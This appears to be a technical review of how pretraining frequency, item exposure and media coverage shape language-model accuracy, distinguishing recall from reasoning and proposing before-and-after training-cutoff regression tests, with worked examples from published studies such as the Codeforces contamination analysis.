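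Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-shaped curve to both coverage and model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference for accuracy and relevance. Using the 16 models with a conventional design and known size, they estimated:

- quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19

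*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. Multiplying a model's size by ten adds 1.48 to *z*, as much as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600. This comparison probably overstates the effect of size relative to exposure, because the number of works is a noisy proxy for exposure, which shrinks its coefficient, and because new papers on a topic often add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

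DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, has 1.6 trillion parameters and an average quality of 0.85. Across the 24 topics, the correlation between its quality and the number of works was 0.02. Yet it scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This pattern is what a ceiling effect would produce, although one topic with ten references is weak evidence.

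Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar effect with 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to overall accuracy. It added 7 points at the easiest level, 30 at the fourth and 2 at the hardest. Li assigned questions to most levels according to which of six models could answer them, so some of this pattern comes from the design of the test.

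### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each. One question was which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis).

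To test whether the model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without thinking first. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of its attempts. To test whether the model could access the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, they asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk and, in the other direction, where Oasis played its first gig. They counted the fact as directly recalled only if the model usually got all four right without thinking.

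The leading models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but directly recalled only 66% to 74%. Smaller models had stored fewer facts. In Google's Gemma3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23% as size grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

The gap between storage and access depends partly on these definitions, since one success shows storage but access requires four. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 83% when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text and 74% when it ran the other way. The passage could also help a model guess the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Still, models did no worse on reversed questions than on the others when they could choose from a list of answers, which supports the view that they had stored the connection but had trouble retrieving it.

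For the leading models, a fact's popularity affects whether they can recall it once stored much more than whether they store it at all. The researchers compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. Multiplying the two rates gives overall recall of about 84% and 60%. If the model had stored obscure facts as often as popular ones, its recall of them would have risen only to 63%. Difficulty recalling stored facts therefore accounts for about 21 of the 24 percentage points between the groups.

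This changes what a slope can show about a strong model. The model may do badly on obscure events even though it has stored their outcomes, and a different prompt may retrieve them. But all the facts came from Wikipedia, so even the least-viewed fifth is better documented than many local events. A model may never have stored the result of a mayoral race that only two newspapers reported.

### What thinking before answering recovers

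Thinking models write out intermediate text before they answer. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, this let them recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. It helped with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. If thinking mainly let models work out answers from other knowledge, this difference should be smaller. However, a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out.

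Gekhman and colleagues found that even meaningless filler text improves recall. They also compared simple questions with ones labeled as needing reasoning or several steps. Thinking improved answers to the complex questions no more than answers to the simple ones. The comparison is imprecise because there were few complex questions, but it provides no evidence that the gains came from breaking problems into steps.

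*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not retrieve stored facts as well as they could by default, and that training which rewards correct answers improves their retrieval. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking and found that thinking raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points, with 12 models showing no improvement. The gains were largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure ones, as one would expect if thinking helps models retrieve stored facts but cannot supply missing ones.

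Higher accuracy after thinking therefore does not by itself show that a model reasoned. If a model predicts past elections from polls more accurately when it thinks first, it may be weighing the polls more carefully or recalling more of the results.

Thinking can also hide recall by narrowing the accuracy gap between obscure and popular subjects. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for obscure subjects and 11 for popular ones, which reduced the gap from 21 points to 12.5. In a test on past events, thinking could make a model more accurate and less dependent on media coverage just by helping it recall more of the obscure outcomes. Better reasoning would produce the same pattern, so a gain on events after the training cutoff would be better evidence of reasoning.

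## Why frequency can also predict performance on reasoning tasks

Models recall a fact better when their training text repeats it more often. But accuracy also rises with frequency in arithmetic, code-breaking and sorting, even on problems whose answers the model has almost certainly never seen. A rise in accuracy with frequency therefore does not by itself show that a model is recalling answers.

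### Multiplying common and rare numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested three open models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. The researchers counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. For each first number, they averaged accuracy over all the second numbers. They then subtracted the average for the rarest tenth of first numbers from the average for the most frequent tenth.

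When the prompt included two solved examples, the largest model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for frequent numbers than for rare ones. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Its accuracy at multiplying by 24 and by 23 differed by more than 20 points. Even the least frequent of these numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so they are rare only relative to the others.

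Conversions between units of time mostly showed the same pattern. With 16 solved examples, GPT-J converted years to months correctly 56.7% of the time, with a gap of 58.7 points. But it converted decades to years perfectly, so there was no gap. The researchers suggest that the model could generalize here because it only had to add a zero. Frequency might still matter on harder versions, though, because a gap can't appear when every answer is correct.

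Part of the gap in multiplication probably arises because some common numbers are easier to multiply by. The most frequent tenth contains only about ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed confounders. But they argue that a model that has learned to reason should do about equally well with common and rare terms. They suggest that the lack of a gap may be necessary, though not sufficient, to claim that a model reasons.

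GPT-3's developers had argued that the model was mostly not recalling answers to sums, because phrases such as "NUM1 plus NUM2" seldom occurred in its training text. Razeghi and colleagues reply that much simpler statistics, such as the frequency of a single number, predict accuracy. Both observations can be true, since a model may answer a sum more accurately when its numbers are common in the training text, even if the sum itself never appears there.

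### Common and rare versions of the same task

The frequency of the task matters as well as the frequency of the numbers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected language models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones because the models learn by predicting the next word. For the same reason, they expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

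One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers online, and explanations of ciphers tend to use a shift of 1 or 3. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is no harder to decode than a shift of 3, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. When GPT-4 failed, it often wrote a fluent sentence of its own. For example, it decoded a message about something that was not planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

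The researchers compared common and rare versions of other tasks too:

| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

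Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which web pages mention about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

The acronym test is particularly informative because the two versions had the same correct answers and drew their input words from the same vocabulary. GPT-4's training data included the words in both versions but had far more examples of joining first letters. The formula test is harder to interpret because GPT-4 could have stored some of the answers. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and many web pages give temperatures in both units.

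McCoy and colleagues also kept the task the same and varied the answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words that rarely occur together.

### What reasoning models changed

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. It scored 100% on first-letter acronyms. On second-letter acronyms it scored 99.9%, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Its accuracy was similar on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared.

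Some effects of frequency remained. The model generated far more text while thinking about second-letter acronyms than about first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost the same on both. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

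Much of the gap therefore disappeared because the model scored nearly perfectly, just as the recall curve flattens when a model knows nearly every fact. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1-preview, so most of these tests are probably too easy to show whether their performance varies with frequency. Researchers need problems that a model sometimes gets wrong, or another measure of difficulty, such as how much thinking the model does.

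Some recent models still do worse on unfamiliar formats. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.7% to 99.6% on arithmetic with two-digit numbers, and lower accuracies with four and six digits. When the model had to write the digits of its answer from right to left, one version's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7%, and another's from 78.7% to 43.8%. People who add by hand also work from right to left, so the reversed order is not obviously harder. However, the paper tested the two formats on different problems, so the drop only roughly measures the effect of format.

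### Three routes from frequency to accuracy

Frequency can raise accuracy in three ways. The training text may contain the answer itself, such as "24 × 18 = 432", and the model recalls it. Or the model may have seen the numbers 24 and 18 often enough to represent them more accurately, which makes the same multiplication procedure more reliable. Or it may have seen enough examples of multiplication to carry out the procedure more reliably with any numbers.

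These explanations make different predictions about a problem that the model has never seen:

| What the training text repeats | New problem, familiar terms | New problem, rare terms | Rare procedure, familiar terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to particular problems | No help | No help | No help |
| The terms | Helps | Little help | Helps |
| The procedure | Helps | Helps | Little help |

Only retrieving a stored answer counts as recall. Using good knowledge of the terms or practice with the procedure counts as reasoning, even though the model's accuracy still depends on its training data. If a model does well on a new problem with familiar terms, it must have used something other than a stored answer, but the result alone does not show which of the two helped.

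Direct evidence links some of models' arithmetic errors to how they represent numbers. A model converts each word or number it reads into an embedding, a list of values that the rest of the network uses. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found a way to read a number's value from its embedding with near-perfect accuracy in several open models. The remaining imprecision explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. Adjusting the embeddings to fit the pattern the researchers found reduced those errors, which suggests that imprecise embeddings cause some of them.

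Frequency could improve embeddings because common words appear in more varied contexts. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on artificial sequences containing 100 invented facts, each a pair of symbols. They varied how many of ten sentence-like templates each fact appeared in. When facts appeared in too few templates, some models could not recall them in a new template. But given the embeddings and output layer of a model trained on more varied text, the rest of the network could learn to generalize from the same narrow text. The task was to recall paired symbols, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to arithmetic.

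Practice with procedures also helps on its own. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that trained on abstract, algorithmic data before training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training improved their later learning. Abstract exercises are unlikely to contain the answers to later test questions, so stored answers probably don't explain the gain.

### Do a model's answers follow the counts?

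Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for signs of memorization in the probabilities that models assign to their answers. They took short phrases from test questions and paired them with phrases of similar meaning from the correct answers. In a translation test, for example, a pair might be a French phrase and its English equivalent. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the training text connects the two phrases:

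- strength of connection = documents containing both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

They then compared this number with the probability the model gave to the answer phrase. If a model merely reproduces the statistics of its training text, the two measures should rank the pairs in a similar order. The researchers used the rank correlation between the two to measure memorization.

They tested Pythia models, which trained on the Pile and range from 13 million to 12 billion parameters. In the larger models, performance generally rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the Pile on all four tests. But the rank correlations differed:

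| Test | Do the model's probabilities follow the counts? | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Yes, with a correlation above 0.35 | Follow them more closely |
| MMLU (knowledge questions only) | Yes, with a correlation above 0.25 | Follow them less closely |
| WMT (translation) | No significant correlation | Produce more phrase pairs absent from the Pile |
| GSM8K (school maths) | No significant correlation | Differ from them more |

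The translation result, for example, shows a slope without this sign of memorization. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn general translation skills from relevant text and transfer them between languages. This is plausible, but their slope compares only six languages. The models translated better in languages with more matching phrases, such as French, than in languages with fewer, such as Hungarian. More text in a language could teach a model more of that language's words as well as give it more practice at translating.

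The maths result is weaker evidence because we can learn little about how more capable models do school maths from models that can hardly do it. The Pythia models solved less than 5% of the problems, so the researchers instead measured how closely the models' written working resembled the correct working.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for two of the tests to make their wording either more or less like the Pile. All five models did better on trivia with the familiar wording and better on maths with the unfamiliar wording. The open model OLMo-7B scored 36.4% on trivia with the familiar wording and 29.8% with the unfamiliar wording, while its maths scores were 2.5% and 3.1%. The maths differences never exceeded 1.6 points, and with only one pair of instructions per test, something other than familiarity could have caused them.

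### Which documents help with which questions

Another way to tell recall from reasoning is to estimate which training documents influenced an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining text. They compared factual questions with three kinds of simple maths problem.

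The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For maths, a document that influenced the answer to one problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents showed how to reach a solution using a formula or computer code. This pattern is consistent with learning a procedure, since a document that helps with many different problems is unlikely to contain all their answers. However, the influence scores are estimates, and the researchers searched only a sample of the training text.

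In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) traced the abilities of a newer model, OLMo3-7B, to broad areas of its training text. They sorted 5.7 million documents into 576 groups by topic and format, such as discussions of social life on question-and-answer forums. The groups linked to reasoning about people differed from those linked to reasoning about science, and this difference was sharper than the one between tests of knowledge in the two subjects.

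The researchers then checked some of these links by making the model "unlearn" selected text. The model's accuracy on questions about social situations fell more when it unlearned influential text about literature than when it unlearned random text from the same area. A model could therefore reason better about elections because it has read a lot about them, even if it has not read the result it is supposed to predict.

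Word frequencies alone can also help predict how well a model does on a test. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on four collections of text. On each of ten tests, models did better when the word frequencies in their training text were closer to those in the test.

To test whether word frequencies affect accuracy, Kim and colleagues filtered two of the collections, keeping the documents that made the word frequencies most like those of seven chosen tests. They trained each model on 70 billion tokens. In one collection, stricter filtering steadily raised accuracy on the chosen tests, by about 14 points for each bit (a unit of information) of improvement in the match. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. Choosing documents by their words also changes their topics and style, so the experiment does not show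 that word frequencies alone caused the gain. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (*Lexical Popularity*, 2026) also study how pretraining affects performance through the popularity of words.

### Memorized phrases inside written working

Text that a model has memorized can influence its reasoning without supplying the answer. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the written reasoning of OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. At each token, they took the model's 20 most likely continuations and compared their probabilities with how often each one followed the preceding words in the training text. A high rank correlation suggests that the model was following a familiar phrase. They calculated similar scores for associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the reasoning.

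In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. The right answer was six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The words "appearing 5" are common in the training text, and the influence of the preceding words scored 0.81, far higher than the other two influences measured. The preceding words were the strongest of the three influences for up to 67% of the wrong tokens that the researchers examined. The highest score is only a correlation, so it does not prove that a familiar phrase caused the error, but the example shows how frequency could lower accuracy as well as raise it.

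Li and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of their tasks. With written working, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82.0% for the common versions to 25.6% for the rare ones, and accuracy on the calculations taken from those problems fell from 89.8% to 39.3%. The rare versions used longer numbers, decimals or binary, which also made them harder, so rarity accounts for only part of the drop.

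The researchers conclude that written working makes a model more sensitive to rarity, but their results on the calculations suggest the opposite when the drop in accuracy is measured as a proportion. Accuracy fell by 50.5 points from the common to the rare versions with working, and by 22.0 points without it. Without working, however, the model solved only 33.3% of the common versions, so it had less accuracy to lose. It lost about two-thirds of its correct answers without working and just over half with it.

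### Choosing the more familiar name

A model can also use frequency instead of reasoning. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times larger, but France appears 211.5 million times in the OLMo-2 models' training text and Brazil only 67.3 million times.

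The researchers trained small, 163-million-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with examples of correct comparisons. At regular points in training, they used a regression to see what best predicted the models' choices. At first, the models tended to choose whichever country's name they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose according to the order of the names in the question, and finally according to the countries' actual sizes.

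The models reached the last phase only when comparisons made up enough of the training text. When the share was zero or 0.01%, they never reached it. At 0.1%, they began to choose by size after about 2,500 training steps. At 1%, they did so within the first 1,000 steps and skipped the phase of choosing by order.

Chan and colleagues also changed the text so that it mentioned all the countries about equally often. The early preference for familiar names became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This is good evidence that unequal frequencies cause the preference. The phases appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every phase appeared for every task and model size.

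Late in training, the small models still had some preference for familiar names and were more accurate when the more familiar name was correct. Larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so choosing the more familiar name often gives the right answer. Similarly, a model that favors well-known candidates would do well at predicting elections that such candidates win, without recalling any results. Researchers can check for this by testing whether accuracy falls when the less familiar option is correct.

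### One sum with common numbers and one with rare numbers

Consider two sums:

- 2024 + 1945 = 3969
- 4022 + 5914 = 9936

Suppose that neither 2024 + 1945 nor 4022 + 5914 appears in a model's training text. Both sums require the same four single-digit additions (2 + 1, 0 + 9, 2 + 4 and 4 + 5) in a different order, and neither involves carrying. But 2024 and 1945 are also years, so they appear in training text far more often than 4022 and 5914.

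Let *t* be the probability that the model represents both numbers accurately enough to add them, and *p* the probability that it then carries out the addition correctly. Let *s* be the probability that it recalls the answer. If it always uses a recalled answer and never guesses correctly by luck, its accuracy is:

- accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t* × *p*

Neither sum is in the training text, so *s* is 0. Both use the same procedure, so let *p* be 0.95 for both. Suppose the model represents each common number accurately enough 99% of the time and each rare one 90% of the time. Its accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 93% on the common sum and 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 77% on the rare one. The gap is 16 points even though the model recalls neither answer.

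Now suppose many websites had posted the sums with their answers, so that the model recalls each answer 80% of the time. Suppose also that these few hundred copies do not improve the model's representation of the rare numbers. They would make little difference to the frequency of 2024.

| | Sum absent from training text | Sum posted on many websites |
|---|---|---|
| Common numbers | 93% | 99% |
| Rare numbers | 77% | 95% |

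Moving down a column shows how the frequency of the numbers affects accuracy, and moving across a row shows how exposure to the sum affects it. A researcher who compared only the unposted sum of common numbers (93% accuracy) with the widely posted sum of rare numbers (95%) might conclude that frequency hardly matters.

### Separate slopes for terms and for items

Term frequency is how often the words, numbers or names in a question appear in the training text. Item exposure is how often that text contains the question with its answer, or the fact that answers it. Only a rise in performance with item exposure, while term frequency is held constant, is evidence of recall.

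The two usually rise together, because text about a famous subject tends to contain more facts about it. Let *T* be the logarithm of term frequency and *I* the logarithm of item exposure. Suppose that both affect accuracy in a straight line:

- accuracy = *a* + *bT* + *cI* + other influences

If a regression omits item exposure, and the other influences on accuracy are unrelated to term frequency, the estimated slope on *T* will be *b* + *cd*, where *d* is how much *I* typically rises when *T* rises by one. Suppose a tenfold increase in term frequency adds 2 points to accuracy (*b* = 2), a tenfold increase in item exposure adds 8 (*c* = 8), and *d* is 0.5. The estimated slope will then be 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6 points. Two-thirds of that comes from recall, but the estimate would also be 6 if *b* were 6 and the model recalled nothing.

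Razeghi and colleagues partly measured both. They counted how often the first number appeared at all and how often it appeared near the correct answer. In multiplication with two solved examples, the gap was 77.6 points using the first count and 89.9 using the second. The larger gap may reflect some stored answers. But the counts with the answer also depend on the second number, so they could separate easy problems from hard ones more sharply.

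Familiar numbers can help a model with arithmetic even when its training text does not contain the sum. By contrast, familiar names alone did not seem to help with the trivia questions in Kandpal and colleagues' study.

Researchers with access to the training text can count terms and items separately and include both counts in the regression. They can also choose questions whose answers don't appear in the text, even paraphrased, so any remaining slope must come from something other than recall.

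The equivalent for media coverage of a mayoral election is to count two kinds of article. Articles that mention the town or the candidates before the vote measure the model's likely familiarity with the terms, and articles that report the winner measure its likely exposure to the result. If both counts are noisy, a regression may attribute some of the effect of one to the other. It is better to compare elections that have equally well-known candidates and equally informative polls, but whose results received very different amounts of coverage.

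## Comparing the effect of coverage before and after the training cutoff

Researchers can test whether recall causes the salience slope by comparing the slope for events before and after the model's training cutoff. A model without a search tool cannot normally recall outcomes from after its cutoff, so if recall causes the slope, it should flatten for those events. If the slope exists only because heavily covered events are easier, it should stay the same.

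### The regression

The researcher records whether the model answered each question correctly, how difficult the question is, how much coverage the event received and whether it happened after the cutoff. The regression is:

- probability of a correct answer = *a* + *bD* + *cS* + *dP* + *e*(*S* × *P*)

*D* is difficulty, measured as the distance from the average question. *S* is media salience, here 1 for heavy coverage and 0 for light coverage, though researchers often use the logarithm of a count instead. *P* is 1 for events after the cutoff and 0 for earlier ones. The coefficients mean:

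- *a*: accuracy on lightly covered events before the cutoff, at average difficulty
- *b*: the change in accuracy for each extra unit of difficulty, which is normally negative
- *c*: the salience slope before the cutoff
- *d*: the change in accuracy on lightly covered events after the cutoff
- *e*: the change in the salience slope after the cutoff, where the slope is *c* + *e*

Recall should make *c* positive and *e* negative. Suppose a model has to name the winners of many equally difficult elections, each with several candidates, and gets these invented scores:

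| | Heavy coverage | Light coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| After the cutoff | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

The gap shrinks by 25 − 2 = 23 points. In the regression, *a* is 55, *c* is 25, *d* is −5 and *e* is −23. Their sum, 52, is the accuracy on heavily covered elections after the cutoff.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It cancels out anything that makes heavily covered elections easier to predict by the same amount in both periods, such as better polls, and anything that makes all recent elections equally harder to predict. The main assumption is that the model's performance gap between heavily and lightly covered elections would be the same in both periods if it had not been exposed to any of them. The estimate is misleading if the measure of coverage is noisier in one period than in the other.

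For elections well after the cutoff, the training text lacks reports on the campaign as well as on the result. Some of the 23 points may therefore come from the model reasoning about campaigns it had read about rather than recalling results. The researcher can reduce this problem by including the main background facts in every question.

### Why the 23 points do not measure skill

Even if the whole 23 points came from recall, they would not reveal how well the model predicts elections without it. Accuracy after the cutoff measures that skill directly, but only for recent elections. The older ones may have been easier or harder to predict. All three rows of this table fit the same four scores:

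| Older elections compared with recent ones | Accuracy without recall (heavy, light coverage) | Points added by recall (heavy, light coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | 52%, 50% | 28, 5 |
| Easier by 5 points | 57%, 55% | 23, 0 |
| Harder by 10 points | 42%, 40% | 38, 15 |

Recall adds 23 points more for heavily covered elections in every row, and this is all that the comparison can establish.

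If older and recent elections are equally hard, the scores also give the share of results the model recalled. That share is the gain from recall divided by the share of elections the model would otherwise get wrong, which is (80 − 52)/(100 − 52) = 58% for heavily covered elections and (55 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 10% for lightly covered ones. The 48-point difference in recall therefore produces only a 23-point difference in accuracy gains.

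### Four patterns of slopes

| Slope before the cutoff | Slope after the cutoff | Most likely explanation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model recalls more of the heavily covered outcomes | A noisier measure of coverage, or too few questions, after the cutoff |
| Yes | Yes | Heavily covered events are easier, or the model knows useful background | Late training text that contains some of the recent outcomes |
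| No | No | Accuracy does not depend on exposure | Equal recall in both groups, or a poor measure of coverage |
| No | Yes | The model recalls nearly all the older outcomes, which hides other effects of coverage | Late training text that contains only the most famous recent outcomes |

When there is a slope on both sides of the training cutoff, a smaller slope after the cutoff still suggests some recall. For example, a fall from 25 points to 15 would suggest it, but a slope of 15 points on both sides would not.

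A strong model that recalls almost every older result could show a coverage slope only after the cutoff, the opposite of the pattern expected from recall. Suppose a model would get 70% of heavily covered elections and 60% of lightly covered ones right without recall, but recalls 95% of the older results in both groups. Before the cutoff it scores 98.5% and 98%, a gap of half a percentage point. After the cutoff the gap is 10 points. A researcher who only checked whether the slope had flattened would miss the recall, but the fall in overall accuracy from about 98% to 65% would be a warning sign.

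### Percentage points or odds

When accuracy changes a lot at the cutoff, the result can depend on whether the researcher measures a gap in percentage points or in odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a pass rate of 80% is odds of 4 and a pass rate of 50% is odds of 1.

*ELABORATION* (2025), a study of competitive programming, reports separate scores for problems that models could have seen in training and problems that were too recent. GPT-4o solved 50.5% of the older medium problems and 31.7% of the recent ones. For hard problems, it solved 20.8% of the older ones and 10.3% of the recent ones. The drop in percentage points was larger for medium problems (18.8 against 10.5), but the odds of solving a problem fell by a similar factor for both (2.2 for medium and 2.3 for hard). Whether exposure mattered more for medium problems therefore depends on which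 measure is used.

In the election example, both scales lead to the same conclusion. The odds of a correct answer were 3.3 times as high for heavily covered elections as for less covered ones before the cutoff, and 1.1 times as high after it. The evidence is weaker when the two scales lead to different conclusions.

### Programming problems before and after September 2021

In March 2023 Horace He, a machine learning engineer, reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, a 2024 paper by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, followed up this observation with a full test of coverage and cutoff together.

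They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021. Their analysis of GPT-4 covered 6,693 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also used Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program, with 765 problems from before the cutoff and 72 from after it. The models wrote programs for the Codeforces problems, and the researchers ran them on the site's test cases. For Project Euler, the models gave only the final answer.

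To estimate exposure, the researchers counted how often public projects on GitHub mentioned each problem by name or number. They then ran a regression much like the one above, using the logarithm of this count as salience. They measured success by the share of test cases passed, and also let the effect of difficulty change at the cutoff. The results for Codeforces were:

| | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
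|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 37% | 16% | 27% | 13% |
| Odds ratio for each log unit of mentions | 1.044 | 1.000 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.038 to 1.050 | 0.986 to 1.014 | 1.017 to 1.030 | 0.998 to 1.030 |

An odds ratio of 1.044 means that the odds of passing a test case rise by 4.4% for each one-unit increase in the log of mentions. A ratio of 1 means no relationship. The first version of the paper, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), used slightly more problems and reported an odds ratio of 1.045 for GPT-4 before the cutoff.

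Before the cutoff, a hundredfold rise in mentions multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.22 (the odds ratio of 1.045 raised to the power of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100). For a problem with a 37% pass rate, that would raise the rate to about 42%. After the cutoff, the same rise in mentions made no difference. This calculation assumes that the logarithm is natural. It almost certainly is, because the charts show typical difficulty ratings as 7.05 to 7.86, and Codeforces ratings run up to 3,500.

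These 5 points are small next to the 21-point fall in GPT-4's overall pass rate. One reason may be that GitHub mentions are a noisy measure of exposure. The researchers collected the Codeforces counts in July 2023, so the counts include nearly two years of mentions from after GPT-4's stated cutoff. GPT-4 may also need only a few copies of a problem to memorize it, in which case further copies would add little.

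After the cutoff, the models were still less likely to solve harder problems. When a problem's difficulty rating doubled, GPT-4's odds of solving it fell by a factor of about 5.6 before the cutoff and about 3 after it. Roberts and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' performance did not come only from memorization.

### How strong the evidence is

The slope clearly flattened only for GPT-4. Judging by the confidence intervals, its slope changed by about 5.6 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error. For GPT-3.5, the intervals overlap and the slope changed by only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also tested Google's Code Bison, which has a later cutoff. Its odds ratio was 1.033 before the cutoff and 1.023 after it, but the second estimate was based on only 217 problems and its confidence interval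 ran from 0.978 to 1.071.

Even for GPT-4, the reported intervals are probably too narrow. The regression treats every test case as an independent trial, and some problems have more than 500. But results for the same problem are closely related, because a correct program passes every test case and a badly wrong one fails most. With *m* test cases per problem and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the standard error should be larger by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). With invented values of *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor would be 3.2, and GPT-4's change in slope would be only 1.7 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. A fair test would have to use the problem, rather than the test case, as the unit of analysis.

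On Project Euler problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of success rose by 47.6% for each log unit of mentions. After the cutoff, neither model solved any of the 72 problems, so there is no way to estimate whether mentions help. The paper correctly reports no significant association after the cutoff, but this is not evidence that the association disappeared. The lack of any successes is consistent with memorization of the older answers, but also with the recent problems being harder.

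Roberts and colleagues checked whether the mix of problems had changed after the cutoff and found no significant difference in difficulty or topic. But they appear to have run the statistical test on proportions instead of numbers of problems, which makes a difference almost impossible to detect. Scaled up to 1,378 problems, their test statistic for Codeforces difficulty would be about 100 instead of 0.073, which indicates a clear shift. The regression controls for difficulty, so this shift doesn't invalidate the result. However, the test cases also changed in ways that the difficulty ratings may not capture. The median input in the public test cases grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it.

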